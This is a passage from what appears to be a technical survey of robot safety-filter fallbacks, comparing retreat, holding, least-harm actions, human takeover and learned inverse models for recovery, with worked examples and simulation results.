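| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreat prevented nearly all the hazards and had little effect on task completion. Holding was no safer and completed about a third as many tasks. This may be because the arm stayed at the edge of the forbidden region while the policy kept trying to cross it, which would also explain why the filter rejected ten times as many actions with holding as with retreat.

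The two methods that stay close to the policy's command left many more hazards than retreat, and their higher completion rates could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues attribute the hazards to small corrections that keep the load near the boundary. In the barrier projection, each corrected movement must leave at least (1 − α)h₀, where h₀ is the clearance beyond the 20 mm margin before the movement. They set α to 0.5, so with 8 mm to spare, the first movement may use up 4 mm, the next 2 mm and the next 1 mm. After a few steps the load is so close to the limit that a small prediction error takes it across. In a test with a slightly different rule, raising α to 0.9 increased the share of hazardous episodes from 10.9% to 17.7%.

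Changing the rule mattered much less than changing the fallback. The experiments also included two other rules. One keeps the load 10 mm from each terminal, and the other combines a 5 mm limit for each terminal with the original 20 mm limit for both. With retreat, all three rules gave completion rates of 43% to 44% and hazard rates of about 2%. With sampled search, the 10 mm rule led to hazards in 35.9% of episodes, more than with no filter.

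The size of these differences depends on the task. When another version of the policy carried a bowl past the battery, only 9.4% of unfiltered episodes were hazardous. Under the 10 mm rule, retreat reduced this to 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks left it unchanged. Holding lowered task completion by only three percentage points, since the filter rejected 3.7% of actions. In another test, with the battery in a new place in every episode, sampled search did better than on the main bench. It completed 74.5% of tasks, and 2.6% of its episodes were hazardous. Retreat completed 70.3%, and 0.5% of its episodes were hazardous.

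Retreat also depends on accurate measurements. Under the 10 mm rule, errors in the terminals' positions with a standard deviation of 20 mm raised its hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. Errors of half that size in the load's estimated dimensions raised it to 12.0%. A position error can make one terminal seem too close and the other too far away, but underestimating the load makes both seem too far away.

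The study took place entirely in simulation and measured danger by distance, not by actual short circuits. It also tested a milder problem than an infeasible decision, because the filter checks one proposed movement at a time, and when it rejects that movement, an acceptable one is usually nearby. The barrier projection failed to find one in only 9% of its interventions, and the robot then held still. The results are good evidence against always choosing the smallest correction, but weaker evidence on what to do when every movement breaks the rule.

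### Taking the least harmful action

When every action breaks the rule, the robot can take the one with the lowest predicted harm. This requires estimating each action's harm on a scale that distinguishes slight violations from serious ones.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that does this without a separate fallback. They define a harm function that is positive when the robot breaks a constraint and larger for more severe violations. A safety critic then learns Q(x, u), the highest harm the robot will reach if it takes action u in state x and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If Q is zero or less, the robot can still avoid any violation after taking that action.

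A second network, the filter, learns to change the nominal policy's action u₀ into the action u that minimises this sum:

‖u − u₀‖² + λ · max(0, Q(x, u) + δ)

The first term penalises departures from the nominal action u₀. The second penalises predicted harm, with a small safety margin δ and a weight λ that grows during training. If some actions are safe, the second term is zero for them, and a large λ makes the filter choose a safe action close to u₀. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ makes the filter choose one with nearly the lowest predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the action with the lowest total penalty is at most D²/λ above the lowest possible value, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. The trained network only approximates that action.

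The cart example shows why λ must be large. At 0.60 m and 0.30 m/s, the cart will cross the 0.50 m line whatever it does. Suppose it chooses an acceleration for half a second and then brakes fully, and the harm is how far it goes past the line. If it keeps its speed constant for that half-second, as the nominal policy commands, it ends up 16 cm past the line. If it brakes at 0.2 m/s², it ends up 7.5 cm past, and at the full 0.4 m/s², about 1 cm. With λ = 1, the filter brakes at only 0.19 m/s², because braking harder would depart too far from the nominal command. With λ at 3.2 or more, it brakes fully. The weight on the slack variable in a control barrier function has the same effect.

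In a simulation of a point that moves like the cart, Zhang and colleagues compared their filter with the known optimal controller. From starts where a violation was unavoidable, the filter matched the optimal average peak harm of 0.150. With a quarter of the usual maximum λ, the harm rose to 0.33, and the filter almost always broke the constraint even when a violation was avoidable.

They then simulated a humanoid with 29 joints that is pushed near an area representing a person. They measured harm by how deeply any part of the robot entered this area, and did not count falling over as harm. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person when the push was too strong. With the new filter, it stayed out of the area in 85.5% of 4,096 runs, compared with 21.5% for a walking controller with no filter and 84.5% for the best barrier-function filter. The one-point lead over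 the barrier filter could be due to chance. In the runs where every method failed, the average deepest intrusion was 0.153 with the new filter, between 0.165 and 0.175 with the barrier filters, and 0.253 with no filter.

In demonstrations without measured success rates, a real humanoid also regained its balance after a light push and fell away from a set of boxes after a strong one. The harm function leaves out how hard the robot hits something and how badly it might injure a person. A robot that minimises this kind of harm could fall away from the person it is protecting and onto someone outside the marked area.

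Tabbara and colleagues use a simpler rule in a filter that takes its constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter works on a latent that a VLA policy's network computes from the images, the sentence and the robot's position. It has a safety critic and an actor, a network trained to propose safe actions. If the critic rejects the nominal action, the filter tests 100 slightly altered versions of it and, in a block-stacking task, 100 actions sampled from the actor. It carries out the acceptable action closest to the nominal one. If none is acceptable, it carries out the mean of the actor's action distribution.

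The mean action is the actor's best single estimate of a safe action, but this rule does not compare its score with those of the rejected samples, so it is the least harmful choice only if the actor has learned well. In a task where the arm moves a block past obstacles, the language-conditioned filter reduced collisions from 76% of episodes to 46%, while completed tasks fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. These figures are for the whole filter, so the mean action may have caused little of the drop in task performance. They show that the filter's safety estimates were often wrong, and the actor that produces the mean action was trained on those same estimates.

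A least-harm rule needs a critic that can rank actions in a dangerous state. Bolla's critics could detect dangerous moments but were barely better than chance at ranking the candidate actions within one. Zhang and colleagues address part of this problem by sometimes running a harm-minimising backup controller during training, so that the critic is also trained on the outcomes of its actions. Without these data, the share of safe runs in the moving-point simulation fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs.

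### Calling a person

A robot can call for help from a person, who can notice things that its sensors and models miss. But the person needs time to respond, and the robot has to be safe while it waits. A cart that keeps rolling at 0.30 m/s covers 3 m in ten seconds. Calling for help therefore works only after another fallback has brought the robot to a safe state that it can maintain. It also requires a working connection and an available person who can see enough of the scene to judge it.

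Under the 2015 emergency-stop standard, an emergency stop stays active until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*. Developers may want robots to call for help less often because each call takes up a person's time, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

### A ladder of four fallbacks

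Zhong and colleagues describe a four-step fallback, which they call a ladder. The robot first performs a braking manoeuvre that its designers have certified in advance. It then reverses to the most recent state in which the filter accepted at least one candidate. Next, it searches again with more candidates, more random variation and a shorter planning horizon. If that fails too, the robot asks a person to take control remotely and saves its recent observations for later study.

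The robot is supposed to try the steps in order until one succeeds. A completed stop presumably counts as success only if the filter then accepts a candidate, since otherwise the robot would never reach the second step.

The whole sequence of fallbacks depends on the first one, the braking manoeuvre. Designers must verify before deployment that this manoeuvre is safe from every state in which the robot is meant to operate. During operation, the filter accepts a candidate only if the robot could still carry out the manoeuvre after the part of the candidate that it executes. If the robot starts in a state from which it can stop safely, and every prediction is correct, it can always stop safely.

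This argument depends on the filter's model never making the robot look safer than it is. The paper excludes cases such as unknown payloads, sensor blind spots and people who step into the robot's path after the check. Suppose the filter's model uses a braking rate of 0.4 m/s², but a heavy load reduces the cart's actual rate to 0.2 m/s². At 0.30 m/s and 0.61 m from the shelf, the cart just passes the filter's check. With the load, it needs 0.225 m to stop and ends up about 0.39 m from the shelf.

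The assumption is most likely to fail when the robot needs the fallbacks, because an unexpected load or a person stepping in can make the filter reject every candidate action and also make the certified stop unsafe. A legged robot's certified manoeuvre cannot be an immediate halt. It might be several steps that end in a stable stance, and designers would have to verify it for every phase of the walk.

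Zhong and colleagues tested their system only in simulation, but they measured computing times on robot hardware. The safety check took 14 milliseconds, while a complete decision, including the learned predictions, typically took 590 milliseconds. The filter and the braking controller therefore run separately and never wait for the learned model.

The paper also proposes reporting the *fallback frequency*, which is how often the robot reaches each step of the ladder. Without it, a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping would look excellent. Each configuration was tested in 600 simulated episodes on LIBERO-Long, a set of tabletop tasks. The policy alone completed 54% of tasks and collided in 18% of episodes. Adding the filter and its ladder raised completion to 55% and cut collisions to 4%, but the robot used a fallback in 11% of episodes and got stuck in 17%. Adding learned ranking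 of the candidates raised completion to 62% and reduced collisions to 3%, fallback use to 8% and stuck episodes to 9%.

These results give one overall fallback rate for each configuration, not a rate for each step, so they do not show how often reversing or searching again solved the problem. They also come from tabletop arm tasks, where stopping is usually safe, so they hardly test the assumption that a safe stop is always available.

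## How an inverse model computes an action that leads to a chosen state

To recover, a robot needs commands that lead from its present state to a safe one. Engineers can derive these commands from the robot's geometry and the laws of motion, or train a network to produce them. Both approaches need a full description of the two states, and for some pairs of states, several different commands would work or none would.

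### Inverse kinematics

Forward kinematics, written p = K(q), gives the position p of a robot's hand from the list of joint angles q. *Inverse kinematics* looks for joint angles that put the hand at a desired position p*, which means solving K(q) = p* for q.

For example, an arm that moves in a vertical plane might have an upper arm and a forearm of 0.30 m each. If its hand has to reach a point 0.30 m in front of the shoulder and 0.30 m above it, the upper arm can point straight ahead and the forearm straight up, or the upper arm can point straight up and the forearm straight ahead. Both postures are correct. No posture reaches a point more than 0.60 m from the shoulder.

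Analytic solvers list the solutions with a formula, where the arm's geometry allows one. Numerical solvers start from a guess and improve it repeatedly:

new q = q + J⁺(p* − K(q))

The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives how far the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. Its pseudoinverse J⁺ converts the hand's remaining error into a small change in the joint angles. *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* (2026) notes that numerical solvers can also account for collisions and posture, but generally must be rerun from different guesses to find several different solutions.

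The result is only a posture. It does not specify how fast the arm should move or how much torque the motors need, and it does not show whether the elbow will hit something on the way.

### Inverse dynamics

*Inverse dynamics* computes the torques that produce a desired motion. For an arm with rigid links, the equations of motion give

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) − J(q)ᵀF

- τ is the list of motor torques, one for each joint.
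- q, q̇ and q̈ are the joint angles, speeds and accelerations.
- M(q) is the mass matrix, which describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration in its present posture.
- C(q, q̇)q̇ covers effects that come from the motion itself, such as centrifugal force.
- G(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity.
- F is the force that the surroundings exert on the hand, and J(q)ᵀ, the transpose of the Jacobian, converts it into joint torques.

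The equation takes an acceleration as input, not a target state, so the controller first plans a smooth path from the arm's present angles and speeds to the desired ones. It then calculates the acceleration at each moment of the path and the torque needed to produce it.

For example, suppose a light arm with one joint holds a 2 kg load level with the joint and 0.5 m away from it. Holding the load against gravity takes 9.8 N·m, and raising it with an acceleration of 2 rad/s² takes another 1 N·m, so the motor should apply 10.8 N·m. If the load actually weighs 3 kg, holding it in place takes 14.7 N·m, so a command of 10.8 N·m lets the arm drop with an acceleration of about 5 rad/s².

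*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses such equations in a safety filter. The humanoid's policy outputs target joint angles, which determine the torques only indirectly. The filter therefore computes safe torques and converts them back into target angles. A humanoid has no motor that moves its trunk directly, so the equations have no solution for some desired accelerations.

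### A learned inverse model

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, point out that engineers can supply such models for a rigid robot, but often not for a soft body or for objects that nobody anticipated. The alternative is to train a network g that takes the present state s and the desired state s* and returns an action:

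a = g(s, s*)

The training data are recorded transitions. Each consists of a state sᵢ, the action aᵢ that the robot took there, and the state sᵢ′ that followed. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared error over N transitions:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖g(sᵢ, sᵢ′) − aᵢ‖²

During training, the state the robot reached replaces the desired state, so the data need no task labels and can come from random movements. *Augmenting Offline Reinforcement Learning with State-Only Interactions* (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses this loss, as do several other works on learned inverse models.

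In a recovery, the desired state comes from an outside source, such as a list of stored checkpoints, so there may be no action that leads to it from the current state. Every pair of states in the training data does have such an action, because the robot moved from one to the other when the data was recorded.

Random movements can also be an inefficient way to collect data. As Baranes and Oudeyer explain, a robot could learn ways to push a ball forward ten times over without learning any way to push it sideways. They had robots set their own targets and practise the ones they were getting better at. This was often much faster than trying random motor commands, and it also showed which targets a robot could not reach.

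### Why the state must include velocity

Suppose the cart is at rest 0.40 m from the shelf and should stop 0.60 m from it. The cart accelerates away from the shelf at 0.2 m/s² for one second, which moves it 0.10 m and leaves it travelling at 0.2 m/s. It then brakes at 0.2 m/s² for another second and stops at 0.60 m.

Now suppose the cart starts in the same place but is rolling towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s. The first command brings it to a halt 0.30 m from the shelf. The second command, which was meant to brake the cart, instead accelerates it towards the shelf. After two seconds the cart is 0.20 m from the shelf and again moving towards it at 0.2 m/s. An inverse model that receives only the distance has to return the same commands for both starts, even though in the second case they bring the cart closer to the shelf.

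For some robots, the model also needs a short history of the robot's movement. Chen, Xiong and Wen (2026) gave their models this history for a soft wearable arm they built, described in *Consistency-Driven Dual LSTM Models for Kinematic Control*. Air-filled muscles drive the arm, and a muscle's length at a given pressure depends on whether it is filling or emptying.

### The recovery routine

An inverse model gives a command for one target. To use it in a recovery, the robot needs a routine around it:

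1. The filter reports an infeasible decision, and the robot sets a deadline. If no checked recovery command is ready by then, the robot goes to step 8.
2. The robot picks a target state s*, such as a recent checkpoint or a safe state from the training data.
3. It queries the inverse model for an action, or a short sequence of actions, that leads from the present state to s*.
4. It clips each command to what the motors can deliver.
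5. It runs the clipped commands through the forward model and checks every predicted state, not only the last one.
6. If they pass, it carries out the first part, perhaps a quarter of a second.
7. It measures the new state and compares it with the prediction. If the two agree and the robot is not yet in the safe set, it returns to step 3.
8. If no proposal passes, the prediction was badly wrong or the robot has used up its attempts, it makes its prepared stop. A robot that cannot safely stand still needs some other prepared manoeuvre here.

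The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a check made before clipping can approve a plan that the cart can't carry out. Suppose the cart is again at 0.40 m, rolling towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s, and the target is rest at 0.60 m. If the plan has two commands of one second each, an exact inverse model returns 0.5 m/s² away from the shelf and then 0.3 m/s² of braking. These commands would bring the cart to the target, but it can only manage 0.4 m/s². With the first command clipped to that value, the forward model predicts that after two seconds the cart will be at 0.45 m, moving towards the shelf at 0.1 m/s.

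The robot can then run the inverse model with the same target but more time. With 1.2 seconds for each command, the inverse model returns braking of 0.39 m/s² and then 0.22 m/s². Both are within the limits, and the forward model predicts that the cart will come to rest at 0.60 m.

Keeping execution short limits the effect of prediction errors, which accumulate. Cibula and colleagues fed their forward model's predictions back into it for ten steps, and the error in the joint angles grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Even after one step, the predicted hand position was off by 6.9 mm on average, more than the 5 mm push that Bolla's filter counts as a violation.

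The comparison in step 7 reveals errors that neither model can detect in advance. If the cart carries an unexpected load, it will have moved less than predicted after a quarter of a second. *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar loop for a simulated farming robot that moves a camera over plants. The inverse model computes a motor command from a target image, and the forward model uses a copy of that command to predict the image. After the movement, the system compares the prediction with the camera image and trains both models further on their errors. A robot in danger would use the comparison to decide whether to continue.

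### Why the filter's usual rule does not work for the check

The forward check in step 5 needs a rule for accepting a path, and the filter's rule is often unsuitable. A filter that tests every state on a path rejects even the best path out of a forbidden region, as it did for the cart standing at 0.40 m.

The problem does not arise when the robot is still within its constraints and the filter has rejected every action only because it was not given a good candidate. The filter can then apply its usual rule to the action the inverse model proposes.

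The barrier projection that Cao and colleagues tested also works outside the limits. It requires a corrected movement to leave a clearance of at least (1 − α)h₀, where h₀ is the present clearance. When h₀ is negative, the clearance must therefore increase. With α = 0.5, for example, a load that is 8 mm too close may be at most 4 mm too close after the next movement.

A robot with momentum may be unable to improve immediately, as with control barrier functions. At 0.40 m and 0.2 m/s, the cart rolls on to 0.35 m even if it accelerates away from the shelf at its full 0.4 m/s², so the rule would reject every command until the cart has stopped.

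A better check would keep the limits that protect people and equipment fixed, so the cart must never touch the shelf, but would let the clearance violation grow by little more than the robot's momentum makes unavoidable. It would also require the path to end in the safe set, or at least closer to it. The 2.4-second plan passes because its closest point to the shelf is about 0.35 m, nearly the best the cart can do, and it ends at rest at 0.60 m.

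Gao and colleagues warn that two actions can lead to the same end state but involve different contact forces or unsafe states on the way, so the check has to cover the whole path. For example, an arm could return to its earlier posture but drag its elbow through a row of glasses as it moves.

When no proposal passes even the relaxed check, the robot could still run the least bad one. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a planner that does this without an inverse model. The planner simulates many sampled movements of a legged robot and scores each on clearance, physical limits and, using a learned test, whether the robot could recover from the final state. If none is acceptable, it chooses the one with the smallest violation. This avoids the problems of inverse models, but the planner can only choose a recovery movement that is among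 its samples.

### When several actions fit

A robot stands in front of a post and wants to be on the other side. In half of its training examples it turned 30° left, and in the other half 30° right. For an output of u degrees, the average squared error is

½(u − 30)² + ½(u + 30)² = u² + 900

This is smallest at u = 0, so the network learns to drive straight into the post. In general, the output that minimises the squared error is the average of all the actions that lead to the chosen state. The two-link arm has the same problem, because the average of its two correct postures is a straight arm pointing up at 45°, with the hand about 18 cm beyond the target.

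More training does not help, because the network has found the minimum of its loss. One remedy is to change the loss so that it measures where the action leads and not whether it matches the recorded one. With a forward model f, the new loss is

‖f(s, g(s, s*)) − s*‖²

Turning left and turning right both take the robot round the post, so both have a loss near zero, while driving into the post has a large loss. *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (2018) introduced a loss of this kind, called *forward consistency*, for robots that imitate a series of images.

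Chen and colleagues trained an inverse model for their soft arm to match recorded commands, and its average error was 43.9 mm. Adding the forward-consistency loss reduced the error to 36.0 mm, and then removing the matching loss reduced it to 30.5 mm. The last result suggests that matching increased the error, as expected from the averaging argument. An error of 3 cm is still large for an arm that has to back out of a narrow gap.

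The other remedy is a *generative* inverse model, which learns a probability distribution over actions and draws samples from it. A simple version is a mixture of K bell curves:

p(a | s, s*) = Σₖ αₖ N(a; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μₖ is the centre of the k-th curve, Σₖ its spread and αₖ the probability of choosing it. For the post, one curve would lie around "left" and another around "right", with almost nothing between them. In *IRIS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, a more flexible generative model that turns random noise into an action in several steps. They chose it because different short movements can produce similar visible progress, especially when the robot touches things.

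Using a model that can represent several solutions does not always help. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) used a mixture model for simulated robots and found that this ability made little difference. The model inferred the action between one state and the next, and over such a short step there are probably few different actions to choose from. Ambiguity should matter more when the target is seconds away or specifies only part of the state.

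If the recovery routine draws a new sample from the generative model in every cycle, the robot may turn left, then right, then left again, and still reach the post. It should keep its earlier choice as long as that choice passes the check.

Ambiguity can also come from the sensors. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an encoder produces the same latent for every image and an inverse model can do no better than return the average action every time. Its training method pairs the encoder with an inverse model and trains them together, so the encoder has to keep the information that distinguishes one action from another. This may not prevent the failure that Mootz and colleagues found, where the latent left out an obstacle, because an obstacle that never moves is of little use for inferring what the robot just did.

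### When no action fits in one step

The cart cannot get from rest at 0.40 m to rest at 0.60 m with one constant acceleration, because any nonzero acceleration leaves it moving at the end and zero acceleration leaves it where it is. If a trained network must output a single command for this move, it will still produce a number, probably close to zero, and the cart will stay in the forbidden region.

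An intermediate target solves this. If the first target is 0.50 m with the cart moving away at 0.2 m/s, the inverse model outputs one second of acceleration. From there, if the target is rest at 0.60 m, it outputs one second of braking. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a planner that selects such subgoals and an inverse model that carries them out.

The planner can itself be a learned model. Li and Zhang use a diffusion model to generate a series of future states and an inverse model to compute the action between the first two. They generate states rather than actions because actions such as joint torques change more abruptly and are harder to model. After each action, the system observes the resulting state and plans again from there. The method worked poorly when it planned from the generated state instead. Li and Zhang wanted to create training data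 rather than rescue a robot, but their result supports replanning from measurements in step 7.

Sometimes a robot cannot return to an earlier state by retracing its movement in small steps, and has to take a detour. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pushes a door shut with an open hand. The robot cannot reverse even the last second of this movement, because it has to grip the handle to pull the door. The planner therefore has to include an intermediate state in which the hand is on the handle.

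### When the states are unlike the training data

A learned inverse model can fail even when its target is perfect and reachable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-Long. They trained an inverse model on 30 demonstrations of each task and used real images from successful demonstrations as its targets. The model completed 76.7% of the runs that began like a training demonstration, but only 19.5% of those that began with an unfamiliar arrangement.

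Training the same model on random movements before the demonstrations raised success to 87.7% on familiar starts and 56.5% on unfamiliar ones. The target images also contributed to the problem, because they followed the demonstration's timing even when the robot had fallen behind. When a planner generated new targets from the current camera image, success on unfamiliar starts was 38.0% without training on random movements and 73.0% with it. The planner had an advantage because its training included videos of all the starting arrangements.

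*Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) attributes 38% of 200 failed runs on CALVIN, a simulated set of household-style manipulation tasks, to the inverse model. In these runs, the robot misplaced objects, missed grasps or caused collisions even when the predicted future was accurate.

Recovery is hard for an inverse model because filters tend to reject every action in unusual states, such as when the arm is wedged or an object is tipping, and demonstrations contain few of these states. Random movements would cover more of them, but a real arm moving at random could break nearby glassware, so this data would have to come from simulation.

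Not every inverse model has this weakness. *A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* (2026) trained a generative inverse model for a simulated soft arm on one family of smooth movements and tested it on movements of a different shape. Its commands were off by only about 0.4% of the actuators' range. But the arm moved through free space, and every test movement was one the simulated arm had just performed, so the test included no obstacles or impossible targets.

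### Pairing the inverse model with a forward model

The same check helps against all of these failures: run the proposed action through a forward model and see whether it leads to the target. Jiang and colleagues do this to create training data for pairs of opposite tasks, such as inserting a peg and removing it. They take a recorded transition from s to s′ and ask the inverse model for the action that leads back from s′ to s. The forward model predicts where this action would really lead, and they keep the reversed transition only if the prediction is within a set distance of s:

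‖s − f(s′, g(s′, s))‖ < β

This is close to what a recovery needs, which is one step of the way back and a test of whether that step exists. The paper also explains that reversing the sign of the robot's last action fails when there is contact or friction. However, it uses the test to select training data in simulation, not to control a robot in trouble. A small distance also shows only that the action reaches the target, not that it does so safely.

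*World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links its models in the same order as the recovery routine. A generator proposes plausible future states, an inverse model infers the actions that would lead to them, and a forward model predicts the results of those actions. The system then executes the action whose predicted result differs *most* from its target state, because the forward model can learn most from it. In simulation, the method needed about half as much data as competing methods. A robot in recovery should instead prefer an action whose predicted result is close to the target state.

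Liu and colleagues also analyse when an inverse model is easier to learn than a forward model. In a simplified linear setting, they prove a lower bound on the ratio of the forward model's expected error E_F to the inverse model's expected error E_I, with both measured in terms of the predicted state:

E_F / E_I ≥ [(dₛ + dₐ)/(2d_z) · dₛ/dₐ] · [σₛ/(λσₐ)]² · [(n − 2d_z − 1)/(n − dₛ − dₐ − 1)]

The state has dₛ variables and the action has dₐ, and the inverse model uses only d_z of the state variables. The number of recorded transitions is n, σₛ is the noise in the next state, σₐ is the remaining uncertainty about the action, and λ is the largest factor by which an error in the action can grow in the resulting state. When dₛ = 100, dₐ = 7, d_z = 14, n = 1,000 and the middle factor is 1, the forward model's error is at least 59 times the inverse model's.

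The inverse model has this advantage because it can ignore most of the scene. It needs the joint angles to infer how an arm moved, but not the position of every cup. The advantage shrinks when several actions could produce the same change in state, since σₐ is then large. A model that ignores the cups also cannot avoid them, so avoiding them depends on the forward model.

This is awkward for the recovery routine, because the check then depends on the model that is harder to learn. The forward model may reject good proposals, or approve bad ones if both models learned from the same narrow data. An inverse model trained with the forward-consistency loss can also learn to propose actions that score well only because the forward model predicts their results incorrectly. A check that does not depend on the training data, such as a calculation of the arm's geometry, would help.

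Results from Shan and colleagues suggest that geometric and learned checks complement each other. They ran 400 simulated trials with each of several monitors, adjusted so that each rejected about 7% of the action chunks the policy proposed. Without a monitor, the first failure was an unwanted contact in 52 trials and a dropped or toppled object in 56. A geometric check with perfect knowledge of the scene reduced these counts to 11 and 49. Their learned check, which predicts an image of the outcome, reduced them to 14 and 25, and the two checks combined reduced them to 9 and 27. A geometric check alone cannot predict whether a grip will hold, and a failed grip is also the main danger when a robot backs away with something in its hand.

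### The nearest existing systems

All the parts of the routine exist, but nobody appears to have published a robot trial in which a learned inverse model proposes actions after the safety filter rejects every action, and a forward model checks those proposals. The work on learned inverse models uses them to perform tasks or improve training. The systems that respond to a rejection compute the way back to a safe state with simpler methods.

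The closest example is probably the retreat in Shan and colleagues' WAtcher, although a single rejected chunk of actions triggers it. During a retreat, the robot sends each joint at most 16 target angles, each within 0.02 radians of the one before, so no joint's target moves by more than about 18°. The arm's ordinary position controller computes the motor commands from these targets. No retreat caused a hazard in 160 simulated trials. In the 400 trials with the learned check, two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop.

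Zhong and colleagues replay a short reverse manoeuvre from stored states, and *SafeLoop* (2026) rolls an arm back to a stable earlier state. Bolla uses hand-written lifts. At least one lift ran in 34 of the 46 episodes that the filter made safe on LIBERO-Spatial and in 21 of 50 on LIBERO-10.

For a stiff arm in free space, these simpler methods may be enough, because the position controller already acts as an inverse model. A learned inverse model could do more when the target includes objects as well as joints, when the body is soft, or when the robot has only an image of the safe state.

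## Returning to a state recorded earlier in the run

An inverse model needs a target, and the robot can use a state it was in recently. A *checkpoint* is a state that the robot judged safe at the time and stored as a possible recovery target. The robot has just come from there, so the checkpoint is usually close by, and the space in between was free a moment ago. The nominal policy was also still proposing acceptable actions there.

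### When to store a checkpoint and which one to use

A full checkpoint would include every object in the scene, but most systems store only the robot's joint angles, which the robot can measure and restore. If a checkpoint also includes speed, the robot should not always restore it. Suppose the cart stores a checkpoint at 1.00 m while moving towards the shelf at 0.30 m/s. Returning to that exact state would send the cart towards the shelf again, so the target should be 1.00 m at a standstill.

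The simplest rule is to store a checkpoint whenever the robot is far from every obstacle. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) does this for a simulated arm, saving its current joint position as the failsafe target. When the arm is close to a collision, the target is instead one of three preset positions high above the table. The unprotected policy hit a newly placed block or another forbidden surface in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the block's position. The protected system had no collisions, but it also corrected the arm's ordinary movements, so the failsafe targets may have contributed little to this result.

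Other systems choose checkpoints based on the task. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subtasks, such as grasping a cup and then moving it, and returns the arm to the start of one of them. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, uses a view of the scene to pick the earliest subtask that would restore whatever is missing. If the cup has fallen, the arm goes back to the start of the grasp, even if a later checkpoint is closer.

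Returning to an old checkpoint takes longer, because the robot has to travel farther and then repeat its work. Returning to a very recent one may leave the robot in almost the same situation. If the cart's latest checkpoint is 0.51 m from the shelf, it can stand there safely, but accelerating towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s² for half a second would bring it too close again.

### Why negating past actions fails

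Running a robot's recent commands in reverse order with their signs changed does not return it to an earlier state, partly because of momentum. Suppose the cart starts at rest 1.00 m from the shelf and accelerates towards it at 0.2 m/s² for one second. It is then at 0.90 m, moving at 0.2 m/s. One second of the opposite command brings it to rest at 0.80 m, farther from its starting point than when the reversal began.

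The cart has to turn round before it can retrace its path. Another second of acceleration away from the shelf takes it back to 0.90 m, moving away at 0.2 m/s. The original command then brings it to rest at 1.00 m. The command's sign does not change, because running a frictionless motion backwards reverses every velocity but leaves every acceleration the same.

Friction breaks this rule too, because it opposes the motion in both directions. If friction slows the cart by 0.05 m/s², the motor must supply 0.25 m/s² to speed the cart up at 0.2 m/s² but only 0.15 m/s² to slow it down at the same rate.

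Contact causes a different error. Suppose a policy tells an arm to lower its hand by 5 cm, but the table stops the hand after 1 cm. Negating the command raises the hand by 5 cm, to 4 cm above its starting point. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) avoids this by recording how far the arm actually moved and reversing that movement. The arm still returns only near its earlier position, because it follows the reversed movements imperfectly.

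To undo a command such as "close the gripper", a robot needs an opposite command. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) notes that most commercial robot controllers already let users step backwards through a program, but only by reversing the order of the commands. If a program lowers the arm and then closes the gripper, stepping backwards would close the gripper and then lower the arm. To undo the program, the robot has to open the gripper and then raise the arm.

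Opening the gripper during a retreat can cause problems, and so can leaving it as it is. When Landeg and Tambe's arm retreats past the moment it grasped an object, its gripper reopens. This puts the object back if the arm has returned accurately, but drops it if the hand is too high. The retreat in WAtcher leaves the gripper as it is, which avoids the drop but can drag a badly held object along.

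### How a joint controller does the inverse model's work

Many robot arms accept a target angle for each joint, which removes most of the trouble with momentum and friction. A joint controller converts the targets into torques, often with a rule like this:

τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇ + G(q)

Here q* is the target joint angles, q the measured angles and q̇ their speeds. The first term pulls each joint towards its target, the second damps the movement, and G(q) holds the arm up against gravity. This rule is a simple inverse model, with the target angles as the desired state. Spalter and colleagues use a joint position controller as their inverse model.

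The controller keeps measuring the remaining error, so it can tolerate a wrong estimate of the load. In the earlier example, a torque computed for a 2 kg load let an arm fall when the load weighed 3 kg. With K_p at 200 N·m per radian, the same mistake would make the joint settle about 1.4° below its target.

But the controller doesn't account for obstacles. If an obstacle holds that joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the first term alone produces 20 N·m, which is a force of 40 N at 0.5 m from the joint. Another component therefore has to choose a safe path to the checkpoint.

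The arm can replay its recorded positions in reverse. This path was free a few seconds ago, but a person may have reached into it since. The arm can also move directly to the stored joint angles, which is quicker but takes it through untested space. A motion planner can search for a new path and check it for collisions if the robot has an up-to-date model of the obstacles.

### A learned choice between continuing, recording and rolling back

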